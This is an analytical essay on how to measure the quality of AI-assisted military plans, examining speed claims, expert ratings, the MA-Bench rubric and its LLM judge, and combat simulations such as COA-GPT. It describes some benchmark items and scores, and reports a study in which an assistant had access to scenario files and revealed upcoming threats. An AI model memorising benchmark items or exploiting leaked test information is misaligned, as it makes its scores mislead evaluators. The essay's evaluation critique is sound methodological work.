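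The 1992 figure is less clear than Fallesen's sentence suggests. In the table in his appendix, 76 percent of staffs "did not develop viable plans nor conduct parallel planning". In parallel planning, subordinate units start planning before the higher headquarters has finished. If the compilers meant that these staffs did neither, at least 76 percent had no viable plan, but if they meant staffs that failed to do at least one of the two, the share without a viable plan could be much lower. Only 64 percent of plans are classed as unsatisfactory in the same table, which is some reason to prefer the second reading, although the compilers may have counted plans and staffs differently.

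The two percentages also measure different things, because the Army counted staffs and the Air Force counted options. Suppose each crew proposes three options, and each option independently has a 48 percent chance of being viable. The chance that a crew has no viable option is 0.52³, or about 14 percent, so about 86 percent of crews would have at least one. The same performance would score 48 percent if an evaluator counted viable options and 86 percent if the evaluator counted crews with at least one viable option.

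The tasks were also very different. A division plan coordinates thousands of people over days, while the DASH crews had an hour to solve tactical problems involving aircraft, ships and sensors. Fallesen attributes poor plans to weak synchronisation, poor use of combat power and failure to consider all the functions a force needs. Calling a plan unviable for those reasons is a much broader judgement than finding that a bomber will run out of fuel. Neither the Army's table nor the Air Force's account defines "viable", so nobody can convert one figure into the other.

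### Counting minutes and options

Speed appeals to evaluators because they can measure it objectively, but they still have to decide what to time. For DASH-2, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Claude's figures of 16 minutes and eight seconds imply that they were 120 times faster. Breaking Defense divided the times by the number of options and calculated that they were 400 times faster. All three figures could be correct for different parts of the work.

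Practice can also make a tool look faster than it is. In DASH-1, in April 2025, crews worked first without software, then with it on similar but not identical scenarios. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold. By the second round, though, the crews had dealt with one such scenario, and the new ones may have been easier or harder. At MASH, an officer said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six. A week's practice probably doesn't explain a gain that large, but it may explain some of it. The organisers could measure the effect of practice by having half the crews start with the tool and half without it.

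The claim for Thunderforge is harder to assess. Thunderforge is a Pentagon project that uses AI agents to help plan at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, Scale AI offers to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 percent and promises results from the project. It doesn't say there how long planning took before, how many plans it timed, or whether the time includes checking the output. The size of the gain is also ambiguous, because cutting time by 36 percent turns 100 hours of planning into 64, while working 36 percent faster turns them into about 74.

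Option counts also lack an agreed definition of a separate option. A program with five aircraft, six weapons and ten take-off times can list 300 combinations for a single target. If the take-off times are a minute apart, a staff officer would probably see no more than 30 real choices. None of the DASH accounts reports how many of the 6,000 solutions would have passed the test of being distinguishable.

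The minutes taken and the number of options produced measure output. They would be the same whether every plan were brilliant or mediocre. More options raise the chance that a very good one is among them, but this helps only if the staff can find it among hundreds of others.

Working on fewer options may sometimes be better. Fallesen reviews experiments in which Lussier gave groups of officers a planning problem about buying, staffing and scheduling a training device. The problem had an objective score, so Lussier could tell whose solutions were best. Groups that had to pick one option early did much better than groups that compared several side by side. Lussier suggests that choosing early suits problems with complex solutions, where the detailed work matters more than the initial choice. The problem involved no enemy, so the result may not apply to battles, but it is a reason not to treat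 having more options as an improvement in itself.

### When is speed worth having?

Speed also has military value in itself. Henley opens the account of MASH by arguing that the force must make decisions faster than any adversary. A good plan is useless if it arrives after the enemy has moved, or too late for anyone to carry it out. Fallesen reports that in the summer exercise of 1991, only 20 percent of the division's orders came early enough for units to implement fully. A tool that delivered the same orders a few hours earlier would have improved the division's chances.

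In the bridge example, finishing early might give the staff time to send a patrol to the piers before the commander has to choose. If the patrol finds no charges, the commander chooses the assault, worth 80. If it finds charges, the commander chooses the crossing, worth 50. For the officer who puts the probability of charges at 20 percent, the expected value is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74, eight points more than the best choice without a patrol. For the colleague who puts the probability at 50 percent, the expected value rises from 55 to 65. This assumes that the patrol gets the right answer and that the enemy doesn't notice it.

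In this case the benefit comes from the patrol. If the staff spends the saved hours waiting for boats that can't arrive before one in the morning, it gains nothing. Speeding up a single step may also save little overall. If each of Ohlund's 13 steps took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would shorten it by only about 7 percent. Checking the results reduces the saving further. If an officer takes two minutes to check each of ten machine options for errors like the one about cloud, that takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews in DASH-2 needed to write three options themselves.

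A faster plan can also lose more in quality than the time saved is worth. To credit a tool for speed, an evaluator therefore has to ask what the staff could do with the extra time and how much worse the plan is for being made faster. Answering the second question again requires judging quality. Beyond a certain point, extra speed makes no difference. If the patrol to the piers leaves at nine in the evening, it can leave on time whether the staff finished planning at noon or at eight, and the finishing time doesn't help the commander choose between the road and the river.

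## What do expert ratings and rubrics show?

No instrument measures plan quality, so evaluators usually ask experienced officers to judge it. The officers may give each plan an overall rating or grade it against a rubric, a list of written requirements. Evaluators then tend to check whether different officers give the same plan the same score.

Checking whether graders agree is sensible, because a score that depends on who grades the plan is of little use, but graders can agree and still be wrong. Suppose five instructors each give the brigade's plan for a road assault 8 out of 10 and its plan for an upstream crossing 5, because they all learned at the same staff college that speed wins river crossings. If slower crossings in fact do better, all five have ranked the plans in the wrong order.

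Expert ratings lack criterion validity, the degree to which a score predicts what it is meant to stand for. An insurer can measure a driving test's criterion validity by comparing drivers' scores with their accidents over the next five years. Nobody can observe plan quality the way an insurer can count accidents, so researchers have mostly compared ratings of staffs with the results of exercises.

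Low agreement between graders limits criterion validity, or how closely their scores can track plan quality. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If the scores of two equally good graders correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, standard test theory implies that neither grader's scores can correlate with plan quality at more than √0.5, or about 0.71. High agreement doesn't guarantee that scores track quality, since the graders may all make the same errors.

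### Choosing the experts

Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, review ways of scoring short exercises in which a player reads about a battlefield situation and writes orders under time pressure. One way is a checklist, on which a player who includes seven of ten required elements scores 70 percent. Biggs and Anderson recommend checklists for students but say that a checklist measures completeness, not quality. An order for the artillery to shell an empty field would still earn the point for giving the artillery a task.

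Another method, expert matching, counts how often a player picks the same option as the experts, so the score depends on who counts as an expert. An instructor may qualify by holding the post, and an artillery officer may qualify by knowing about guns. Biggs and Anderson note that even minimal experience might be enough in a new field such as drone warfare.

Experts may also disagree about the best option. Biggs and Anderson suggest giving students only questions on which the experts agree. That makes sense for teaching beginners, but an evaluator who did the same with plans would discard the close calls, where a commander most needs help. Biggs and Anderson also report a concern that tests of this kind may be better at finding agreement on what not to do than on what to do. For example, the officers at the bridge all reject the late assault but can't agree on the other two plans.

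A more radical answer is to let experts define what is correct. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) surveys research on how experienced people decide under pressure. Klein writes that this research treats the experts' strategies as the standard because it concentrates on tasks with no right answer. In the founding study, researchers interviewed fire commanders about more than 30 difficult incidents. The commanders had made over 80 percent of their decisions in less than a minute and reported that they did not compare options. They recognised the type of situation, imagined carrying out the usual response, and went ahead if they saw no flaw.

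Expert practice is useful for describing how experts think, but using it as the standard for correctness is circular, because no observation could then show that the experts are wrong. Fire commanders at least have an independent claim to expertise, since they fight many fires and soon see whether each one goes out, whereas a military officer can write plans for twenty years without seeing one used in a war.

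### Ratings of staffs and the results of exercises

Fallesen summarises research from the 1970s and 1980s on whether US Army command groups with better staff work were more effective. The strongest result comes from a 1978 study by Olmstead and colleagues, in which the quality of a battalion's staff processes correlated at 0.71 with its effectiveness. Process quality therefore statistically accounted for about half of the variation in effectiveness. In a 1973 study, Olmstead and two other colleagues had found that how often staffs used the processes made no significant difference. Together, the studies suggest that how well a staff carries out processes such as briefings matters more than how often it does so.

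Carter, Lockhart and Patton (1984) found no significant correlation between staff processes and the outcome of the battle, but this is compatible with the finding above because they observed only five battalion exercises. If each exercise counted as one case, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.71 roughly three times in four.

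Carter and colleagues did find significant correlations between battle outcome and three other ratings: the staff's competence, how well its members kept to their own functions, and how closely they followed Army doctrine. If there were only five cases, these correlations must have been above 0.88 to be significant, which is suspiciously high for something as hard to define as competence. Experts who have just watched a staff lose are likely to think less of it, so the outcome may have influenced the ratings. Fallesen does not say whether the experts knew the result when they rated the staffs.

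The choice of criterion also matters. Fallesen describes a survey of six armoured battalions by Ruscoe and Cary, who found that battalions that spent more time acquiring and understanding information were more effective. But they scored effectiveness from personnel actions, strength levels, qualification results and soldiers' feelings about their unit. A well-run battalion probably does well on all of these, but none of them measures how it performs in battle.

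### When the same observers rate both

*Battalion Command Group Performance in Simulated Combat* (Barber and Kaplan, 1979) covers a larger sample of 27 command groups, each consisting of a battalion commander and staff. Each group spent a day and a half fighting a computer-driven battle, with a defensive or covering mission on the first day and an attack on the second. Eight observers rated the groups from 1 to 3 on 50 subtasks, such as analysing information to predict the enemy's intentions. They also gave overall ratings on a five-point scale that compared each group or staff member with earlier ones.

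Barber and Kaplan wanted to know which subtasks mattered most. They write that the quantitative results of the simulated battle would ideally have measured effectiveness objectively, but the simulation was not yet realistic enough for its results to reflect how well a group had performed. They used the observers' overall ratings instead. The subtask ratings for concentrating combat power at the right place and time had an average correlation of 0.65 with the overall rating, compared with 0.15 for using artillery and other supporting fire.

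The trouble is that the same observers supplied both numbers. Suppose an observer's rating of a subtask is x + h and the overall rating is y + h. Here x is how well the group did the subtask, y is how well it did overall, and h is how much the observer happens to like the group. Even if x and y are completely unrelated, the ratings will correlate because h is in both. If all three vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation is:

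r = Var(h) / (Var(x) + Var(h)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Barber and Kaplan grouped the subtasks into 12 tasks, ten of which had average correlations below 0.55. Shared impressions could produce correlations of that size even if none of the subtasks affected performance. Such impressions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the data can't show how much of each correlation reflects the subtasks' effect on performance.

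Several details of the study make this worse. Seven of the eight observers also helped to run the exercise, and four of them played the company commanders who received the staff's orders, so they knew how the battle was going when they rated the staff. The group's overall rating averaged the opinions of these four and a monitor. The monitor also rated the battalion commander, and that rating correlated with the group's at 0.92. When several observers had rated the same subtask, Barber and Kaplan used the highest correlation, assuming it came from the observer with the best view. This also pushes the averages up, because the highest of several correlations is often partly due to chance.

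The monitor also judged whether each group had accomplished its mission, and the subtask ratings generally had no significant correlation with this judgement. The judgements varied little on the second day, when the monitor thought that 79 percent of the groups had succeeded and the rest had marginally succeeded. The first day was a fairer test because the results varied more, with 61 percent successes, 13 percent marginal results and 26 percent failures. Even on that day, the group's overall rating correlated with the mission judgement at only 0.50. The subtask ratings therefore predicted observers' opinions of a group better than they predicted whether it had accomplished its mission.

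Barber and Kaplan acknowledge that rater bias may have influenced which subtasks looked important. They planned to compare the ratings with the results of the simulated battle once the software was good enough. A simple improvement would have been for one set of observers to rate the staff's work without hearing how the battle went, and for another to score the result without seeing the staff.

They also warn against using such correlations to decide what is essential. If every staff remembers to order fuel, the ratings for fuel will hardly vary and can't correlate with anything. An evaluator who dropped fuel from the rubric for that reason would not notice when a staff forgot to order it.

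The evidence as a whole makes it plausible that better staff work leads to better results, but none of these studies measured success in a real battle. The researchers also rated staffs rather than plans, and a good staff can write a poor plan.

### A test where success is visible

The criterion problem is easier in fields where anyone can see whether a plan worked. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plan and carry out 134 simulated household tasks. Another language model then rated each plan's quality from 0 to 3. Within each planning method, the correlation between rated quality and success was no larger than 0.181, so the ratings accounted for at most about 3 percent of the variation in success.

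The correlations may be weak because the judge gave most plans high marks. The average was above 2.4 for nearly every method, and scores that hardly differ can't predict much. Another possible explanation is that the agents ignored their plans, but this seems less likely. When Oota and colleagues merely showed the agents their plans, the agents carried out the steps in order only about a quarter of the time, but the correlations were also weak when the software made the agents follow the plan's structure.

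Tidying a simulated kitchen is very different from seizing a bridge, and another judge might have done better. But these tasks had clear goals and no enemy, which should have made good plans easier to recognise. The result suggests that even if a language model gives sensible reasons for its scores, it may not be able to identify which plans will work.

### How MA-Bench grades a brief

MA-Bench, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to grade AI on military planning with a rubric. It covers mission analysis, the first step of planning. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises. For each, the model receives ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, and must write a brief of at most 3,000 words. The documents contain some unconfirmed reports and inconsistent figures, and the rubric also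 tests whether the model identifies them.

The experts also wrote 1,257 pass/fail items, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Each item tests for one thing and belongs to one of three tiers. In the first tier, the answer is in a single document. In the second, the model has to combine several facts, and in the third it has to infer something that isn't in any document.

One crisis involves a US operation to protect civilians in Cuba. A first-tier item is whether the brief mentions that the President has declared a no-fly zone. A third-tier item is whether it identifies the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing plans for regime change, which could make the operation look like an invasion.

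Each item also has a weight for its importance. The table applies the weights to a small hypothetical rubric for the brigade at the river.

| Severity | Weight | Invented item for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | States that the bridge must stay intact |
| Important | +5 | States that the brigade may not shell the village |
| Slightly important | +2 | Notes that the bridge can bear a tank |
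| Detrimental | −5 | Treats the enemy reserve's staying put as a fact |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | Records as a fact that the bridge has no charges |

A brief's score is the total weight of the positive items it satisfies minus the total weight of the mistakes it makes, all divided by the total weight of the positive items, here 16. A brief that includes the first two items and makes no mistakes scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that includes all three but says there are no charges scores much lower, (16 − 9)/16, or about 0.44, even though it leaves nothing out.

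### What the models missed

The best of the 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 got 58 percent and Claude Opus 5 got 56 percent. Because the test covers only ten crises, each weighted score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the test can distinguish the top models from the bottom ones but not models ranked next to each other.

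The 62 percent includes items that a brief gets right by not making a listed mistake. There are 157 such items, so a blank page would get about 12 percent of all items right, although its weighted score would be 0. Muse Spark 1.3 included 59 percent of the things a brief should contain.

The models did worse as the items required more inference. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58 percent for facts stated in one document, 49 percent for conclusions that combined several facts, and 33 percent for inferred judgements. The models were also better at repeating limits on what the force may do (72 percent) than at working out what information the commander still needs (31 percent). In the bridge example, they would be more likely to mention the ban on shelling the village than to say that someone should inspect the piers before the commander chooses a plan.

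Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that most of the failures are omissions rather than errors. They searched the judge's explanations for keywords and classed 60 percent of the failed items as omissions and under 2 percent as incorrect or unsupported statements. The search left 28 percent unclassified.

The contrast comes partly from the design. Seven eighths of the items test whether the brief includes something, and a brief usually fails such an item by omission. On the items that describe a mistake, the models made the mistake 27 percent of the time, or about four times per brief. The true number of errors is probably higher, because the judge doesn't see the source documents. If a model invents an enemy battalion and no item mentions it, the judge can't detect the error.

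The word limit also affects which model ranks first. Without it, the average model's score rose by about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. Longer briefs also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70 between the rankings for length and score, compared with 0.26 under the limit. Under a rubric, a point earns credit wherever it appears, but a commander with ten minutes to read may never reach a point on page 15. The limit is a reasonable way to make the models prioritize, but it is still a choice by the test's designers.

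### What the agreement figures mean

A language model, GPT-5.6, graded all the briefs. To check it, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four planners with military planning credentials grade 190 items from ten briefs. They measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the fact that graders sometimes agree by chance. It is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

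The planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 items. On the other 164, the model judge agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time. The majority failed 66 percent of these items and the judge failed 57 percent. Two graders who failed items at random at those rates would agree on about 52 percent (0.66 × 0.57 + 0.34 × 0.43). Kappa is therefore about 0.54 ((0.78 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52)).

The planners agreed with one another less, at 0.42, but this does not show that the judge grades better than they do. The 0.54 figure measures the judge's agreement with a majority, which averages out individual quirks, and it excludes the 26 items the planners found most contentious. Other figures in the paper allow fairer comparisons.

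| Comparison | Kappa for the judge | Kappa for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| With individual planners, on average | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| With the majority of three other planners, on average | 0.46 | 0.52 |

On both measures, the judge agrees with the planners slightly less than they agree with each other. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe it as grading like a fifth planner, which seems fair. The figures may slightly overstate its agreement, because the researchers used the same 190 items to choose the judge and its instructions. Its agreement with the majority was about as high on inferred judgements as on stated facts, which is reassuring because the inferred items are the most valuable and the models fail them most often.

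Agreement was much lower on the most serious mistakes, with a kappa of 0.21 between the judge and the majority. The planners' notes suggest that the wording was confusing, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers corrected 13 items before grading the models, but the number of serious mistakes per brief is still the least reliable figure in the results.

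Two other language models regraded some or all of the briefs and ranked the tested models in nearly the same order as the first judge. No judge favoured models from its own company by more than 0.03. The three judges agreed with one another more than the planners did, with kappas from 0.61 to 0.70. This may be because they grade more carefully than tired people. Similar training data may also lead them to grade alike, in which case a third model's agreement is weaker evidence than a third planner's would be.

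These results are good evidence that people and models apply the rubric fairly consistently. They don't show that the rubric's requirements are the right ones, because the planners decided only whether the brief met each requirement. Like the judge, they saw the brief and the rubric but not the source documents.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to rate whole briefs against the source documents to show that a higher score means a better mission analysis. This would be a valuable and fairly cheap next step, but it would still compare one expert judgement with another. It also wouldn't show that staffs with higher-scoring briefs go on to write better plans.

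### No human briefs to compare with

Nobody knows how a human staff would score on MA-Bench. The planners graded briefs but didn't write any, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. A score of 62 percent therefore can't be read as 38 points below a competent staff's. In Fallesen's experiment on choosing courses of action, officers missed 78 percent of the facts that experts considered necessary. The tasks are too different to compare the numbers, but people don't score 100 percent on experts' lists either. A few human briefs, written under the same word limit and mixed in with the models' briefs before grading, would give the scale a reference point.

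Three of the paper's four authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military, and the paper doesn't mention this. The company has an interest in how buyers measure such software. For example, low scores for ordinary models could help sell a system built on top of them, and MA-Bench can grade such systems too. This doesn't make the results wrong, and sceptics can check them because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have released the documents, rubrics, briefs and individual verdicts. Nobody can check the Air Force's 97 percent that way. But a test that guides purchases should have independent authors, or at least some items written by independent people.

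### Is an omission a fault if nothing goes wrong?

The best argument for rubrics is that some omissions are faults regardless of what happens later. If the brief for the bridge doesn't mention the ban on shelling the village, the staff has done its job badly even if the gunners never fire in that direction. A grader can find the omission on Wednesday night without predicting what the enemy will do, and outcome bias can't affect the grade because there is no outcome yet.

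Rubrics also narrow disagreements and make them easier to examine. Two officers who rate a brief 6 and 8 may not know why they differ. If they grade it item by item, they may find that they disagree only about whether a vague reference to allies is good enough. One such reference appeared in the Cuban crisis, where a brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph listing seven partner governments three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners". The judge failed it, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues defend the verdict by arguing that somebody has to call the embassies. An officer who would simply look up the list might be more lenient.

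The argument is strongest when two briefs are identical except that one includes a necessary warning. That brief is better, as long as the warning doesn't crowd out something else. The argument is weaker when each brief omits something different, because the grader then has to decide which omission is worse. Under MA-Bench's weights, five slightly important points are worth 10, more than the 9 for one critically important point. Few commanders would accept that trade if the critical point was that the bridge must stay intact. The models finish in almost the same order if every item counts equally, so the weights hardly affect which model looks best on average, but they can change which of two briefs scores higher.

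### Whose doctrine?

Critics of rubrics object that a rubric makes its authors' beliefs the standard. A brief gets no credit for a good idea the authors didn't have. For example, the commentators who admired Napoleon's march from Mantua never mentioned the alternative Clausewitz proposed, so a rubric they wrote for the siege would have had no item for it.

Doctrine also changes. Klein reports that the Army revised its staff manual, FM 101-5, to encourage officers to make decisions by recognition as well as analysis. Under a rubric based on the older manual, a staff that recognised a familiar problem and developed one good solution might have lost points for not comparing it with alternatives. Lussier's experiments, in which the groups that chose early did better, suggest that such a rubric could penalise better work. Carter and colleagues found a correlation between following doctrine and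 winning, which is some evidence against this, though it comes from a handful of exercises.

The objection is weaker for some items than for others. No plausible change in doctrine would make it acceptable to record a guess about explosives as a fact. It is more debatable whether a brief should name the enemy's "centre of gravity", the source of strength the enemy depends on. One of the critically important items in the Cuban crisis is about how protecting civilians would weaken that centre of gravity, and an officer who finds the concept unhelpful could write an excellent analysis and still fail the item. MA-Bench also covers only the first step of planning, where staffs mostly agree on what they need to find out. Anyone writing a rubric for choosing between the road assault and the upstream crossing would have to take a side on how many casualties are worth accepting to save an hour.

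Because the MA-Bench briefs are public, critics can test how much the choice of doctrine matters. They could replace the items they dispute, regrade the same briefs and see whether the models' ranking changes. A buyer choosing between models can ignore the dispute unless the ranking changes. If it does, the buyer has to decide which rubric to trust. To justify using theirs, the critics would need to show that briefs that score higher on it lead to better results.

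## What does winning a simulated battle show?

Evaluators who use ratings and rubrics judge a plan before anyone opposes it. A combat simulation adds an enemy by using a computer model to calculate movement, losses and results for opposing forces, so it can give every plan an outcome without a war. An evaluator can start the road assault and the upstream crossing from the same position against the same defenders, which no real army can do. They can also run each plan 388 times, which is enough to tell a 60 percent success rate from a 50 percent one.

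### From a plan to a score

A simulator needs more exact instructions than a battalion does. *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019) describes SWAP, a prototype from Norway's defence research institute. A planner draws movements and target areas on a digital map, and the software turns them into commands that simulated units can carry out. The simulation then calculates the resulting engagements and losses, and the time and supplies used.

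The list of commands limits what a plan can contain. SWAP had two kinds of movement, fast and cautious, and commands to seize an area, support an attack by fire or breach an obstacle. If the brigade wanted to mislead the enemy by sending a few trucks downstream with their headlights on, SWAP could represent only the trucks' movement, not the deception.

Once the battle starts, the program works through it in small steps of time. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, use a simulator in which bombers and fighters attack a defended command centre, following plans that language models wrote. At each step the units move and fire, and the program uses chance to decide which shots hit. The probability of a hit at distance d is:

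p = p₀ × (α + β × (1 − d/R))

R is the weapon's maximum range, p₀ is its basic chance of hitting, and α and β add up to 1. If p₀ is 0.8 and α is 0.5, a missile hits 60 percent of the time at half its maximum range and 40 percent of the time at maximum range. If α is 0.9, it hits 72 percent of the time at maximum range. Somebody has to choose α, and a plan that sends the bombers around the edge of the defences will look much better if α is 0.5 than if it is 0.9.

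After many runs, the program counts how often the plan succeeded. Huang and colleagues combine this success rate with penalties for losses, ammunition use and straying from the planned route, and call the result a "Plan Quality Score". The penalty weights serve the same purpose as U in the formula for plan quality, so people who value aircraft differently will want different weights.

Running the simulation more times reduces only the error due to chance. After 10,000 runs, a result of 50 percent estimates the program's own success rate to within about one percentage point. If the value of α is wrong, every run uses the same wrong value.

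### Two attrition laws, two winners

The equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War show how much can depend on one assumption. Suppose Blue has 100 units and Red has two separate groups of 60. Under plan A, Blue marches out to fight the groups one at a time and loses 10 units on the way. Under plan B, Blue stays put and fights both groups together. All units are equally good, and each fight continues until one side has no units left.

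Let x be Blue's strength and y be Red's. Lanchester's square law describes aimed fire, where each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dx/dt = −ky and dy/dt = −kx

Dividing one equation by the other gives x dx = y dy, so x² − y² stays constant during a fight. In plan A, Blue meets the first group with 90 units. Since 90² − 60² = 4,500, Blue destroys that group and has √4,500, or about 67, units left. Blue then beats the second group with 30 units left, since 4,500 − 60² = 900. In plan B, 120² − 100² = 4,400, so Red wins with about 66 units left.

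The linear law describes unaimed fire into an area, where losses also depend on how many targets the area contains:

dx/dt = −kxy and dy/dt = −kxy

Both sides now lose units at the same rate, so x − y stays constant. In plan A, Blue has 30 units left after the first fight. Red's second group destroys them and has 30 units left. In plan B, Red wins with 20 units left.

| | Square law | Linear law |
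|---|---|---|
| Plan A: meet the groups separately | Blue wins with 30 left | Red wins with 30 left |
| Plan B: meet them together | Red wins with 66 left | Red wins with 20 left |

Under the square law, Blue gains so much from catching the enemy divided that it could lose 15 units on the march and still win. Under the linear law, Blue has to destroy 120 units whether they arrive together or separately, so plan A loses ten units on the march and gains nothing from it. The two columns differ only in their assumption about how soldiers kill each other, and that assumption decides which plan ranks higher.

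### COA-GPT and StarCraft

One of the first tests of a language model as a military planner used the science-fiction strategy video game StarCraft II. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write courses of action for a mission to attack across a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The mission ran on a custom map, with the game's siege tanks standing in for Abrams tanks. The attacker had 16 units and the defender 17.

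A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each unit that retreated back over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. COA-GPT, working from text alone, scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the mission by trial and error, although their scores came from a previous paper. The strongest of those programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds.

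After two rounds of human feedback, the best version's average score was 3.4 percent below that of a human expert, who played the mission 15 times. Every plan got the same feedback, which was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation and most of the ground force against the enemy's artillery. These are important tactical choices, so the final score partly reflects the judgment of the person who gave the feedback.

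The comparison with the expert also mixes planning with execution. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units, but controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the game, while COA-GPT's units followed one opening order to the end. Relying on a single order makes the game, in one way, a cleaner test of a plan than a real battle, because nobody can fix a bad plan halfway through. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, and Goecks and Waytowich suspect that this was due to the lack of later control.

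The 50 runs of each version are also closer to five independent results than to 50. They consist of five plans run ten times each, and because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, runs of the same plan give nearly the same result.

A bigger limitation is that the model knew where every enemy unit was, and the enemy hardly reacted. The game's standard AI kept the defenders at fixed positions by the crossings and sent their aviation unit around a fixed route. The formula for plan quality then has only one situation s, with probability 1, as if someone had told the brigade's staff whether there were charges on the bridge. The test therefore gives a plan no credit for guarding against surprises.

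The score therefore shows that GPT-4 Turbo could turn a description of a battlefield into workable orders that did well against a passive defender. That was impressive in early 2024. Current models are far more capable, but they would still face the same passive defender in this game.

### What the score rewards

COA-GPT's scoring deducts no more for losing a tank unit than for losing a scout, and destroying one enemy unit can cancel out either loss. The published rules give no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission. A commander who values the objective highly might well prefer a plan with a lower score.

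Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses COA-GPT as a case study and compares reliance on such numbers with the "body count" of the Vietnam War. American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and a later survey found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure of success. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, similarly warns that optimising for casualties or territory risks repeating old mistakes about attrition.

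The choice of measure can change how teams rank. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) compares three ways of controlling a team in a game: hand-written rules, a language model that directs trained fighters, and trained fighters with no one directing them. The undirected fighters had the best ratio of kills to deaths but the fewest wins, winning 17 percent of their games against the hand-written rules and 19 percent against the team with the language model.

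### Who plays the enemy

Newer simulators improve on COA-GPT's test by having enemies that fight back, but this makes the score depend on what controls the enemy. In the easier of Huang and colleagues' two scenarios, plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time when another language model, GLM-5, controlled the defence. When the researchers' own specially trained model controlled it, Gemini's success rate was 48 percent.

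Huang and colleagues also ran seven plans against three versions of the defence, and the plans' ranking changed. The first version had no model for predicting where the attacking aircraft would go, the second had an ordinary prediction model, and the third had one trained to give more weight to the bombers. A tougher enemy would matter less if it lowered every plan's score equally, as the scoring in AdvPlan-Bench does. The table gives each plan's success rate in percent.

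| Plan | No prediction | Ordinary prediction | Bomber-focused prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 90 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 66 | 80 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 84 | 50 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 68 | 70 | 66.7 |
| 6 | 74 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 78 | 80 | 73.3 |

Plan 3 does best against the first defence, plan 1 against the second, and plan 7 against the third. Plan 3 drops from best to worst when the defence gains an ordinary prediction model.

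Some of this is probably chance. The paper reports 100 repetitions, but every figure in the middle column is a multiple of 10 percent and every figure in the last column is a whole number of fifteenths, which suggests 10 and 15 runs respectively. A plan with a true success rate of 70 percent will score anywhere from 50 to 90 percent in most sets of ten runs.

Huang and colleagues' simulator is two-dimensional and its battles last at most 20 simulated seconds, though they call it "high-fidelity". They regard the defence that defeats more plans as the better test, but a stricter test is not necessarily more accurate. If the real enemy cannot predict the bombers' route, only the first column is relevant.

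### Credible advice, no better results

Simulations can also test whether a planning tool helps the person using it. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to protect a simulated site from intruders, attacks and accidents, with and without advice from a language model. The researchers judged most of the advice credible. But when the site was busy, people investigated 67 percent of threats with the assistant and 84 percent without it. They resolved about 42 percent either way.

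Eye tracking suggests why. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, and watched the simulation about a quarter less than they did without it. An evaluator who only rated the advice would have missed this, which is a good reason to run the simulation. The result may not apply to trained staffs, because the ten participants worked for the company that makes the simulator and had no military experience.

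In the experiment, part of the assistant received the scenario's configuration files at the start and sometimes revealed upcoming threats to users. If a planning program can read what the enemy will do, its score is very weak evidence of how well it plans.

### A base of sand

All these results depend on how well the simulator represents combat. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argued that many of the US military's models had almost no empirical foundation. They had built and used such models, and they called the Defense Department's approach "fatally flawed". The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) traces this complaint back to a 1975 RAND study that called for moving talent from building models to collecting evidence. In 1980 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, called the scientific understanding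 of conventional war "relatively primitive".

Davis and Blumenthal first charge that the military spent little on finding out how combat works. Without that knowledge, modellers relied on detailed calculations of which weapon destroys which, and these often predicted loss rates far higher than any in history. Organisations then accepted new models for poor reasons, such as that they gave the same answers as the old ones faster, or that they agreed with the most senior officer's impressions.

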